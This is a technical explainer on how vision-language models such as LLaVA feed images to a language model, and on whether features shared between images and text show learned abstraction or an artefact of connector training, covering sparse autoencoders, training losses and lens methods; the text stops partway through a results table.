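# Shared image and text features in vision-language models: learned abstraction or a connector trained to fit text

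## How images are fed to a language model, and why shared features are disputed

A vision-language model is an AI system that accepts images as well as text and replies in text. Developers usually build one by connecting two existing networks. The first is a vision encoder, which turns an image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and the second is a large language model, which learned from text alone to predict the next word. The connector between them, also called an adapter or projector, is a small network trained to map the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space.

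Researchers who look inside vision-language models often find features, roughly internal signals for particular concepts, that respond both to a picture of a thing and to its name. Some take this as a sign that the model has an abstract concept of the thing, independent of how it is presented. But the connector was trained to make images usable by a language model that had been trained only on text, so the overlap may simply be a result of that training. Judging between these explanations requires some detail about how images enter the model.

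### From photograph to answer

The standard research example is LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), built from the vision encoder CLIP and the chat model Vicuna. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a revised version, LLaVA-1.5. Current models are far more capable, but interpretability researchers still work with LLaVA-1.5 and close copies of it, so its numbers are the most relevant here.

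When a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a dog on a lawn and asks what animal it shows, the software pads the photograph to a square and scales it to 336 by 336 pixels. It then cuts the image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. One patch may contain an ear and another only grass.

The patches go into CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, so text had already shaped the vision side before any language model was involved. CLIP's image network has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Each layer mixes information between patches, so the vector for the ear patch also carries some information about the rest of the picture. LLaVA-1.5 takes the vectors from the second-to-last layer, one per patch, each with 1,024 numbers.

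Vicuna cannot take vectors of that size. In its 7-billion-parameter version, every word vector has 4,096 numbers, and the connector converts image vectors to that length (*OnceSelect*, 2026). In the first LLaVA, the connector was a single matrix **W**, which turned each image vector **z** into **h** = **Wz**. This matrix holds about 4.2 million numbers, well under a thousandth of what the language model holds. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a simple nonlinear function between them. Either connector produces 576 image tokens, each the same length as a word vector. These tokens need not resemble any word, because a 4,096-dimensional space has ample room for them to lie far from all the word vectors.

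The software also splits the user's question into words and word pieces and looks up a vector for each one in a table. It puts the image tokens and word vectors in one sequence, and Vicuna's 32 layers process the image and text positions with the same weights. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it works as intended, "dog" is among the most probable.

The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes another design, in which a connector compresses each two-by-two block of patches into one image token and extra connectors add image vectors directly to the first three layers of the language model.

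### Which parts training changes

Training usually begins with an alignment stage. For the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues used 595,000 captioned images to train only the connector, keeping the vision encoder and the language model frozen, so that the language model would give the correct caption a higher probability. They describe this as training "a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". In LLaVA-1.5, the same stage takes about six hours on eight GPUs.

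The next stage, visual instruction tuning, trains the model to answer questions about images, so the training target is text, as in the first stage. LLaVA's developers trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples and left the encoder frozen. GPT-4 had written those examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the pictures.

Which parts stay frozen varies a good deal from one model to another:

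| Model | Alignment stage trains | Later stages train | Frozen throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | connector | connector and language model | vision encoder |
| Qwen3-VL | connector | all parts | none |
| CLIP joined to Gemma-2-2B | connector | connector | vision encoder and language model |

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built the research model in the last row so that training could change only a linear connector. Qwen3-VL is closer to current practice. Its developers first aligned the connector on about 67 billion tokens (units of text or image), then trained every part, including the language model, on roughly two trillion more tokens of mixed text-only and image-and-text data. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) also describes updating all parameters during instruction tuning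 as the usual recipe.

If the language model stayed frozen, all its features formed before it received any images, so only the connector can explain why images activate them. If the language model was also trained on images for trillions of tokens, its features may have changed too, and the connector may be only part of the explanation.

### Residual stream, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model of this type keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at every position in the sequence. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original input vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer computes its output from the running vector and adds it back in. The stream starts from the word's entry in the lookup table at the position of "dog", and from the connector's output at the position of the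 ear patch. Attention layers copy information between positions, which is how image content reaches the position where the model forms its answer. The residual stream has the same length at every position and every layer, so a researcher can compare the vector of an image token with that of a word, number by number.

Examining single numbers or neurons reveals little, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular to one another. On this view, a feature is a direction in the model's internal space, and it is active when the vector at some position extends far enough along that direction. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, although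 much interpretability work assumes it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding these directions. It is a separate network that researchers train, after the fact, to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few active entries in a large dictionary of features. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder (no relation to the vision encoder) first computes an activation for each feature *i*:

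fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the internal vector, and wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights and a learned offset. A decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which makes the description sparse. The number λ sets the balance between them.

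A toy case shows the trade-off. The residual stream has only two numbers, and the dictionary has three features, whose directions are dog (1, 0), grass (0, 1) and car (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder weights equal the directions, every offset is −0.5, c is zero and λ is 1. If the vector at the word "dog" is (3, 0.5), the dog feature gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and grass gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Car comes out negative, which the encoder turns into 0. The decoder returns (2.5, 0). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the penalty is 2.5, for a total of 3.0. With every offset at zero, the SAE would rebuild the vector perfectly, from dog at 3 and grass at 0.5, but the penalty alone would be 3.5. So training settles on the description with one active feature, even though it is slightly wrong.

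An image token from the ear patch might be (2, 0.4). The dog feature then has an activation of 1.5, and the other two features have activations of 0. The dog feature is a shared feature because it is active for both the word and the picture.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, the biggest with about 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. A person or another language model has to label an SAE's features, for example as "dog", by looking at the inputs that activate them.

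### Three explanations for one feature

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text and still found many features that respond to images, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They give this as one reason for calling the features highly abstract. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose more generally that a model learns one shared space in which inputs with similar meanings lie close together, whether they are English, Chinese, computer code or pictures. They contrast this with a model that keeps a separate region of its space for each type of data. LLaVA is one of the models they use as evidence.

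The sceptical case starts from how LLaVA was trained. Venhoff and colleagues point out that when the language model stays frozen, the connector has to map images into the model's existing representational space. Training can also increase the overlap deliberately. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) added a term to the connector's training that rewards image tokens a text-trained SAE can reconstruct. The rate at which the most active text features matched something in the picture then rose more than threefold on average, even though the language model was frozen throughout and its concepts could not have changed.

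There are three explanations to tell apart.

*Imposed alignment* is overlap that exists because a connector was trained to produce vectors that a text-trained model already handles. On this account, the dog feature fires for the photograph because activating it was an effective way to make a language model whose weights were fixed output the word "dog". This leaves open whether the feature is a rich concept or little more than a direction that makes the word "dog" more likely.

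*Reuse of a text concept* is the claim that the connector routes images to a general concept the language model had already formed from text. A concept of a dog, for example, would respond to "dog", "poodle" and a description of a barking pet. The connector still learned the routing in training, so reuse and imposed alignment are compatible, and an experiment that establishes one does not refute the other. If reuse is right, the abstraction is real but came from text alone. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ask why such a small connector is enough to adapt a language model to images. Some of the hypotheses they collect would make reuse easy: training on text may leave a model with implicit knowledge of how things look, or separately trained vision and language models may arrive at similar structures.

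*Learned abstraction* is the strongest of the three. It means that the representation formed because it serves both images and text, and that it isn't tied to the surface form of either. This requires that training on both kinds of input can change the representation. No feature inside a frozen language model can have formed this way, but features in Qwen3-VL could have, given how it was trained.

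The way the connector is trained weakens the case for treating shared features as evidence of abstract concepts. That case rests on the fact that pixels and letters have nothing in common on the surface, so an internal signal that responds to both must be tracking the thing itself. The argument is persuasive if the two inputs reach the signal independently, but here training adjusted the connector until its output worked in a system made for words. One would therefore expect a good deal of overlap whether or not the model has an abstract concept of a dog, so finding that overlap does little to show whether it has one.

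The dispute matters in practice because a developer might want to use a feature identified in text to monitor what a model does with images. Templeton and colleagues also report features for deception, bias and dangerous content, which could be used this way. If such a feature is a learned abstraction, there is some reason to expect it to work on images too. If training the connector imposed the overlap, the overlap may be limited to concepts that the training captions covered well, and captions mention deception far less often than objects such as dogs.

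One way to avoid the connector is to study a natively multimodal model, which trains on images and text together from the start rather than fitting images to a finished text model. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, call the fullest form of this approach "early fusion" and give Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, as an example. They also use "native" more loosely, for models such as Qwen3-VL, whose language model began as a text model and whose training began with a connector.

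## What connector training rewards, and what each explanation predicts

Descriptions of connectors often suggest that training teaches them to imitate text, which is a fairer description of some models than of others. Liu and colleagues wrote that LLaVA's first training stage aligns image features with the language model's word embeddings (its table of word vectors), but the loss they minimised, which measures how far the model is from the right answers, has no term for that resemblance. Some other developers do include such a term.

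### The standard loss

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, provide a clean example. They fitted a connector with about 50 million parameters between the vision encoder of Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and kept both of those frozen. Each training example has an image x, a question q and an answer a. In the supervised stage they minimised

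L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(aₙ | xₙ, qₙ)

over the connector's weights θ alone. This is the cross-entropy of the answer. The model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the answer's tokens, each given the image, the question and the earlier answer tokens, so the logarithm turns into a sum over tokens. If the right answer is the single token "dog" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss on that example is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.8 brings the loss down to 0.22. LLaVA's first stage uses the same loss, and so do the models that Krojer and colleagues trained.

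To see what this does to an image token, take LLaVA's single-matrix connector, where **h**ᵢ = **Wz**ᵢ. The gradient, which determines how training changes **W**, is

∂L/∂**W** = Σᵢ **g**ᵢ**z**ᵢᵀ, with **g**ᵢ = ∂L/∂**h**ᵢ

The sum runs over the image tokens. The vector **g**ᵢ has 4,096 entries, and each is the rate at which the loss changes with the matching entry of **h**ᵢ. The training software computes **g**ᵢ by working backwards from the answer through every layer of the frozen language model. The calculation never compares **h**ᵢ with the vector for "dog" or any other word. If a small change to **h**ᵢ makes the right answer more probable, training adjusts **W** toward producing that change, whether that brings **h**ᵢ closer to a word vector or further away.

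*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from the same observation, that the usual loss acts directly only at text positions. It adds a second loss at the image positions, which pulls the final vector of a patch showing part of a cat towards the vector the model uses to output "cat". This second loss would add little if ordinary training already had the same effect.

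In most measurements, the connector does not place image tokens close to word vectors. Lee and colleagues compared each image token entering GLM-5.2 with every word vector, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The best match averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same lengths. The match was this weak even though the developers started from a connector built for another language model and adapted it using the two models' vectors for 95,369 shared tokens. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found best matches of only about 0.1 for most patches, and *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 nearly perpendicular to its word vectors.

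*LangBridge* (2025) disagrees, reporting that image tokens in LLaVA-style models correlate strongly with related words and concluding that the connector places them within the text embedding space. The two readings are partly compatible, because the word nearest to an image token can be relevant even when it isn't very near. But cosine similarities this small are hard to reconcile with the connector having been trained to copy word vectors.

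### Why usable vectors need not look alike

A small example shows how a language model could treat two vectors as the same when they barely resemble each other. Suppose that everything the model computes depends on a single direction in its input, the unit vector **w**, and that the perpendicular unit vector **u** has no effect. The word "dog" has the vector **w**, and the connector turns a photograph of a dog into **w** + 10**u**. The model then gets **w** · **w** = 1 from the word and **w** · (**w** + 10**u**) = 1 from the photograph, so it responds to both in exactly the same way. Their cosine is

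1 / √(1² + 10²) = 1 / √101 ≈ 0.10

Training has no reason to remove the 10**u**, because the loss does not change along **u** and the gradient in that direction is zero.

Real language models usually rescale each vector before a layer processes it, so a large unused part would shrink the part the model uses. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) found that in several models, image tokens and word vectors still differed in length by an order of magnitude after the connector. The example still works with rescaling if word vectors also have unused parts. Let the word vector be **w** + 10**v**, where **v** is a third perpendicular direction with no effect on the model. Both vectors now have length √101, so rescaling affects them equally and the model still responds to them in the same way, but their cosine falls to 1/101, or about 0.01.

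Conversely, the vectors **w** + 10**u** and −**w** + 10**u** have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, but the model gets +1 from the first and −1 from the second. A high similarity score may therefore come entirely from a component the model doesn't use.

In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) found something close to this in 13 real models. They replaced every image token leaving the connector with random noise scaled to the same length. Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but four standard measures of similarity between image and text positions could not reliably distinguish the noise from the real images. They trace this to the language model's weights, which push whatever passes through them towards a few common directions. In GLM-5.2, the cosine between the average image token and the average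 text token rises from 0.02 at the input to 0.91 at the last layer, but such a rise need not reflect any shared content. Real images did differ from noise in that they overlapped with text along several directions, while noise overlapped mostly along one.

Research on model stitching ran into a similar problem without any text. In stitching, researchers join the first half of one frozen network to the second half of another through a small trained layer, and take good performance as a sign that the two networks represent things in similar ways. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares two ways of training that layer in image classifiers. In "task loss matching", the layer learns to make the final classification correct, much as a connector learns from answers. In "direct matching", it learns to reproduce the vectors that the receiving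 half normally gets.

Balogh and Jelasity checked their methods by stitching networks to themselves and testing whether each layer came out as most similar to itself. It always did with direct matching, but with task loss matching it did in 64% of cases for one type of network and 24% for the other. They attribute the failures to the trained layer producing vectors that are quite unlike the normal ones but still lead to the right class. So a working LLaVA connector is weak evidence that LLaVA's vision encoder and language model represent the world alike.

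### Objectives that require resemblance

The plain form of direct matching is not available for a vision-language model, because a text-only model has no vectors of its own for a photograph. Developers who want image tokens to resemble text have to choose a substitute target, and these targets differ in how literal a resemblance they require.

BLIP-2, built at Salesforce by Li, Li and colleagues (2023), has one of the looser requirements for its connector. The connector, called the Q-Former, has an image side and a text side, and is first trained on captioned images with three losses. A contrastive loss makes an image's vectors more similar to its own caption than to other captions, a matching loss trains the connector to tell true pairs from false ones, and a third loss trains it to write the caption. Li and colleagues then attached the Q-Former to a frozen language model and trained it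 on that model's output. The captions that shaped the image vectors were therefore in the Q-Former's own representation, and a linear layer sits between that representation and the language model's.

Park, Lee and Sohn (2024), in *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction*, compare images with the language model's word vectors directly. They average an image's tokens into one vector **z** and turn its similarity to each word vector **w**ₖ into a probability:

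P(k) = exp(**z** · **w**ₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(**z** · **w**ⱼ / τ)

The constant τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The caption goes through the same steps, and the loss rewards accurate prediction of the caption's assignment to words from the image, and of the image's assignment from the caption.

Park and colleagues also measured the modality gap, here the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. The gap was 1.378 before training and 0.972 after training on captions alone. Adding contrastive and matching losses reduced it to 0.870, and adding the assignment loss reduced it to 0.725. So the ordinary caption loss brings images somewhat closer to text as a side effect, but explicitly training for alignment brings them closer still.

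In one pairing, Park and colleagues trained the connector with the assignment loss alone, so it got no training signal from the language model's output. The frozen model could still caption pictures, scoring 49.6 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. The caption loss alone gave 51.7, and the best mixture of the two gave 69.9. Vectors that resemble the right words are evidently of some use to a language model even when they haven't been trained for that use.

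AlignVLM makes the resemblance part of the design. In the connector that Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, describe, every image token is a weighted average of word vectors,

**h** = Σₖ pₖ **e**ₖ

where **e**ₖ is the vector of vocabulary item k and the weights pₖ are positive and add up to 1. The image token cannot leave the region that averages of word vectors occupy (their convex hull). It can still be unlike any one word. Over 100 document images, no vocabulary item had an average weight above 0.0118. Masry and colleagues take this to mean that patches are broad mixtures, although an average over many patches would look broad even if each patch used only a few words.

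Masry and colleagues also found that the items with the most weight were largely punctuation marks, which corresponded to blank white areas of the page. Training had apparently made punctuation represent blank space. So even an image token made entirely of word vectors need not mean what those words mean in text. They trained the language model from the first stage on, so it could adapt to such new meanings.

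The term that Kravets and colleagues add to the ordinary loss requires resemblance at the level of features. It is

(1/|M|) Σₗ ‖SAEₗ(**h**ₗ) − **h**ₗ‖²

where **h**ₗ is the image token at layer l, SAEₗ is a sparse autoencoder trained on text at that layer, and M is the set of layers they constrain. The text features that rebuild the image token don't have to be the right ones. A dog patch rebuilt perfectly from features for cars would satisfy it, and only the ordinary loss on the answers works against that. Because their results come from this combined objective, they say little about what LLaVA's training does by default.

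"Trained to mimic text" accurately describes the connectors of Park and colleagues and of Kravets and colleagues. It is true of AlignVLM by construction and partly true of BLIP-2, but misleading for LLaVA and GLM-5.2. Those two models' connectors were trained to produce output that a text model can use, though this training may still have imposed alignment.

### How much a connector can fit

Even if a connector sends every training image to the right concept, that may not be evidence that images and text have a common structure. An affine connector, **h** = **Wz** + **b**, with 1,024 input numbers has 1,025 adjustable weights for each output number, made up of one row of **W** and one entry of **b**. Choosing a target for one image gives one linear equation in the weights for that output. With 1,025 images there are as many equations as unknowns, and a solution exists for any choice of targets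 as long as the image vectors do not all lie in one flat subspace of lower dimension. Similarly, a straight line can pass through any two points with different horizontal positions.

The solution is easy to write down. Add a 1 to the end of each image vector, make the results the columns of a square matrix **Z**, and make the targets the columns of a matrix **H**. Then

[**W** **b**] = **HZ**⁻¹

hits every target exactly. The targets could be absurd, with dogs going to "carburettor" and carburettors to "Tuesday", and the fit would be just as perfect.

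Real connectors train on far more than 1,025 images:

| Connector | Training data |
| --- | --- |
| Krojer and colleagues | 12,000 steps of 8 captioned images, or 96,000 in all |
| Lee and colleagues | 131,072 conversations about images, used twice |
| LLaVA, first stage | 595,000 captioned images |
| Kravets and colleagues | 595,000 captioned images, then 665,000 further examples |
| BLIP-2 | 129 million images |

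LLaVA's first training stage uses about 580 times as many images as the affine map could send to arbitrary targets, so a good fit at that scale depends on some regularity in the data. This count is only a rough guide. A two-layer connector like LLaVA-1.5's has about 21 million weights, five times as many as the single matrix. The answer loss is also easier to satisfy than a fixed target, because many different vectors would produce the same answer.

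A more serious problem is that there are far fewer concepts than images. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories. That is below 1,025, so an affine map could send the average image vector of every category to any 1,000 word vectors. A new photograph of a dog will probably lie near the old ones and end up near the same target. Testing on new photographs therefore isn't enough to rule out an arbitrary assignment that the connector learned category by category, so the test has to hold back whole concepts.

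### What the three explanations predict

The table lists what each explanation predicts for six tests. "Overlap" means that a picture of something activates the features that its name activates in text.

| Test | Imposed alignment | Reuse of a text concept | Learned abstraction | Can it separate them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder never trained on language | Overlap, perhaps weaker | Overlap, perhaps weaker | Overlap, perhaps weaker | **No**, not alone |
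| Concepts absent from connector training | Overlap fails, except near trained concepts | Overlap persists if images and text have similar structure | Overlap persists only if other training covered the concept in both | Yes, if overlap persists |
| Connector trained on shuffled captions | Correct overlap disappears | Correct overlap disappears | Correct overlap disappears | **No**, gives a baseline |
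| Native training | No reason to expect overlap | Overlap, with the concept forming from text first | Overlap, with images helping to form the concept | In part |
| Swapping image and text activations | Works for naming, may fail for other questions | Works for whatever the model learned from text | Works in both directions, including for visual properties | Yes, if the questions go beyond naming |
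| Visual detail with no name | No shared feature, and poor use of the detail | No shared feature, and poor use of the detail | Good use of the detail | **Not** the first two |

CLIP was trained on captions, which may explain some of the overlap in LLaVA. Replacing it with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, removes that possibility. But the connector is still trained on captions, which is enough for all three explanations to predict overlap. Krojer and colleagues' models wrote worse captions with DINOv2 than with encoders trained on captions, but this could be due to which information DINOv2 encodes as much as how it encodes it.

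Holding concepts back from the training data makes the test much stronger. Suppose a researcher trains a connector from DINOv2 to a frozen language model on data with no zebras in the pictures or the captions. If a photograph of a zebra then activates the zebra feature at the image tokens, it does so without any part of the system having been trained on that pairing. The connector might still have inferred the match from horses and stripes. That would also be a kind of common structure, but a less impressive one, and the researcher could check for it with concepts that have no close relatives in the training data. Failure would be harder to interpret, because reuse does not strictly require a connector to generalise to new concepts. The connector might have to learn the mapping for each concept separately.

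The shuffled-caption control pairs each training image with another image's caption. The connector can then learn what captions are like in general, but not which caption belongs to which image. All three explanations predict that correct overlap will disappear. The control is still useful because any text features that remain active on image tokens show how much overlap arises without matching content.

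Shuffling does not always remove all the information about which images go with which text, however. In *Unsupervised Vision-and-Language Pre-training Without Parallel Images and Captions* (2020), a model trained on separate batches of images and text came close to one trained on true pairs. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) describes a method for aligning images with text when no image has its own caption in the data. Neither paper involves training a connector on wrong captions, but both show that unpaired data can carry this information. If some correct overlap survived the control, it would point to structure that images and text already share.

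Overlap in a natively multimodal model would show that shared features do not require a connector. It would not show how the features formed, because joint training also rewards correct text about images, and the model might still form a concept from text and attach pictures to it later. Comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained on the same text without the images would help to test this. If the images helped to form a concept, the text-only model's version of it should differ.

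In swapping experiments, the most important choice is which question to ask the model. Given what connector training rewards, it would be unsurprising for a dog photograph's activations to still produce "dog" when they replace the word's activations. It is more informative to test whether they also lead the model to answer that the animal barks or is a mammal. The direction of the swap also matters, because copying a word's activations into an image position mainly tests how the language model handles word activations, which it learned from text. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes the general point that compatibility in one direction can hide a mismatch in the other.

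*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has already tested models on details that have no name. The models saw a point marked on an object in one picture and had to choose the matching point from four in a second picture. Some points had well-known names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others had none, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. When it could reason step by step, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL chose correctly 65% of the time for named points and 48% for unnamed ones. Comparing the model's internal vectors for the points gave 69% and 62%. The model therefore had most of the information about the unnamed points but often failed to use it.

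The difference was larger with drawn shapes. The same model matched familiar shapes such as stars almost perfectly, but it matched randomly generated squiggles correctly 57% of the time. Comparing internal vectors instead gave the right match for 86% of the squiggles. Teaching models made-up names for the squiggles improved their performance.

Imposed alignment and reuse both predict this dependence on names, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. It does count against a broad form of learned abstraction in Qwen3-VL, where training on images could have produced features for such details. But Shahgir and colleagues also found that training models directly on the matching task worked better than teaching them names, and left the image tokens less word-like. The dependence on words thus seems to be a result of standard training that further training can change. A model could also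 handle squiggles badly and still have an abstract concept of a dog.

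## Reading image tokens with tools made from text

A direct way to check whether an image token resembles text is to find the word or sentence it resembles most. Researchers do this with "lenses", methods that compare an internal vector with vectors whose meaning in text is already known and return the closest matches. The results depend heavily on the lens. In the same models, one lens returns hardly any fitting words for image tokens in the early layers, while another returns them for most tokens.

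### The logit lens

At its last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary item, to score every possible next word. The logit lens takes this step early. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, using the text model GPT-2. For the vector **h**ₗ at layer l, the lens computes

p = softmax(**W** norm(**h**ₗ))

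where norm is the model's final rescaling, **W** is the output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "dog" gets the highest probability, the lens reads the vector as "dog".

In GPT-2, the readings went from nonsense in the early layers to rough guesses at the next word, and then to good guesses. They almost never matched the input word at that position, even right after the first layer. *interpreting GPT* also points out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and the lens would then return nonsense. So a failed reading in an early layer is weak evidence that information is missing, for words as well as images.

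Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the lens to LLaVA-1.5. They took 170 photographs, each containing an object about half as wide and a third as high as the picture, and counted how often the lens returned the object's class name at the patches the object covered. At the best layer for each photograph, 23.7% of those positions gave the right name. The best layer was on average number 25.7 of 33, presumably counting the input. Picking the best layer separately for each photograph inflates the result a little, but requiring the exact class name lowers it, because many positions gave more specific words. On a patterned sweater, the lens returned "diam" (probably the start of "diamond") and "cross". *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives a similar example from LLaVA, in which the tokens on a plate are uninformative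 in the early layers and read as "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on.

Neo and colleagues were surprised that this worked, since LLaVA isn't trained to make predictions at image positions. They suggest that the language model builds up predictions in the same way at every position, whether or not they are used. That would also explain some stranger readings. When a patch contains the printed word "couch", Krojer and colleagues found that the logit lens can return "potato", a plausible next word. In a picture of apples, Neo and colleagues found numbers at background positions, possibly a count of the apples. The numbers were still there after the researchers replaced the image tokens at those positions with an average one, so the language model had apparently added them. A word that becomes readable in a late layer may therefore come as much from the language model's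 processing as from the connector.

### Words in context

Krojer and colleagues argue that the logit lens compares image tokens with the wrong thing. The rows of the output matrix stand for predictions, and the word vectors in the input table have no context. Their own method, LatentLens, uses the vectors that a language model computes for words inside sentences. It has four steps:

1. Run about three million short phrases through the language model as plain text. The phrases come from Visual Genome, a collection of pictures in which people described individual regions.
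2. At eight layers, store the vectors the model computes at the word positions, with at most 20 per vocabulary item at each layer.
3. Take an image token from any layer and compute its cosine with every stored vector, whichever layer that vector came from.
4. Return the five closest, along with the phrases they came from.

One of the closest matches for an image patch on a church tower was the vector for "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower with clocks.

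Someone then has to decide whether such a match fits the picture. Krojer and colleagues gave this job to GPT-5, which saw the picture with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words without their phrases. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words named something in the box, expressed a related idea, or described something elsewhere in the picture. The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves as a check, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was 0.68. It is defined as

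κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so these figures put pₑ at about 51%. The judge is thus far better than chance, but it differs from people on roughly one token in six.

GPT-5 accepted 68% of image tokens with LatentLens, 32% with a lens that used the nearest vectors in the input table, and 24% with the logit lens, averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested. Krojer and colleagues built nine of the models by joining three language models to three vision encoders. They kept both frozen and trained only a three-layer connector on captions. Most of these nine scored between 60% and 85% at every layer, starting from the input. The other six were released models, and their scores varied more, from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

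The image-only encoder DINOv2 did as well as the encoders trained on captions. Joined to LLaMA3-8B, it gave 77.4%, compared with 62.3% for SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text. So the resemblance doesn't depend on the encoder having learned from language. It also doesn't track how well a model describes pictures, since captions from the DINOv2 models scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, while those from the other models scored 6.6 to 7.1.

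The 68% figure may be too high. LatentLens's stored words all come from descriptions of pictures, while the two older lenses choose from the whole vocabulary, including code and word fragments, so some of LatentLens's advantage may come from having better candidates. The judge also seems to accept fairly coarse matches, since a random thousandth of the stored vectors was enough to reach 58% in three of the models.

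A nearest-neighbour search also returns a match for every vector, including vectors that carry no information about the picture. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, estimate that about 40% of the image tokens entering models such as LLaVA-1.5 carry no information specific to the image. One group of these tokens is nearly identical from picture to picture, and its closest entry in the input table is the fragment "igh"; for another group, the closest entry is "jav". Deleting both groups from LLaVA-1.5 barely changed its average benchmark score, which went from 52.7 to 52.8. If this estimate is right, only about 60% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens carry information specific to the image. That is close to the share that LatentLens made readable in that model, though the two methods may not have picked out the same tokens.

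LatentLens also shows which layer's text vectors an image token resembles most, and it is usually a later layer than the token's own. With the language model OLMo-7B and SigLIP, most of the closest matches for image tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, they came from layer 16, whichever layer the image token was taken from. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and all six released models show a version of it. Their explanation is that a word starts as an entry in the embedding table and picks up meaning from its context over several layers, while an image token has already been through a whole vision encoder. The vectors in the frozen models fit this explanation. By layer 4, a text token's cosine similarity with its own starting vector has often fallen below 0.4, but an image token's often stays above 0.8 until the middle layers.

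Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They found that the lengths of informative image tokens fit the middle layers better than the input, and that feeding image tokens straight into the middle layers was sufficient. This helps explain the very low cosines between image tokens and word vectors described earlier, since the input table was probably the wrong place to look for a close match.

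### Making a picture from a word

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, starting from a word and searching for a picture whose internal vector resembles the word's.

The researchers feed a word such as "octopus" to Gemma 3 4B, a vision-language model from Google, and record the word's vector at some layer. They subtract the average vector of 100 unrelated words, to remove what all words have in common, and call the result the concept vector. They then adjust a plain grey image over 600 steps, each time changing the pixels to raise the cosine similarity between the concept vector and a weighted average of the image tokens at the same layer. The average gives more weight to patches that already resemble the concept and, at first, to the centre of the picture.

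An unconstrained search of this kind tends to produce patterns that activate this particular model but look like static to anyone else. To discourage this, Wybitul and colleagues built the picture from coarse and fine components together, and randomly shifted it and added noise at every step. They showed the finished picture to GPT-5, which had no part in making it, and asked for a one-word guess. If GPT-5 answers "octopus", the vector for the written word must have contained enough information to draw something like an octopus.

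They tried more than 100 concepts in 13 categories. GPT-5 got the question in two forms, one of which named the category ("What animal is in the image?"). These are approximate recognition rates for layers 1 to 10:

| Category | Concepts | With the category named | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 10 | 40–50% | 45% |
| Seasons | 4 | 50–75% | almost none |
| Activities | 10 | 40–50% | 15–30% |
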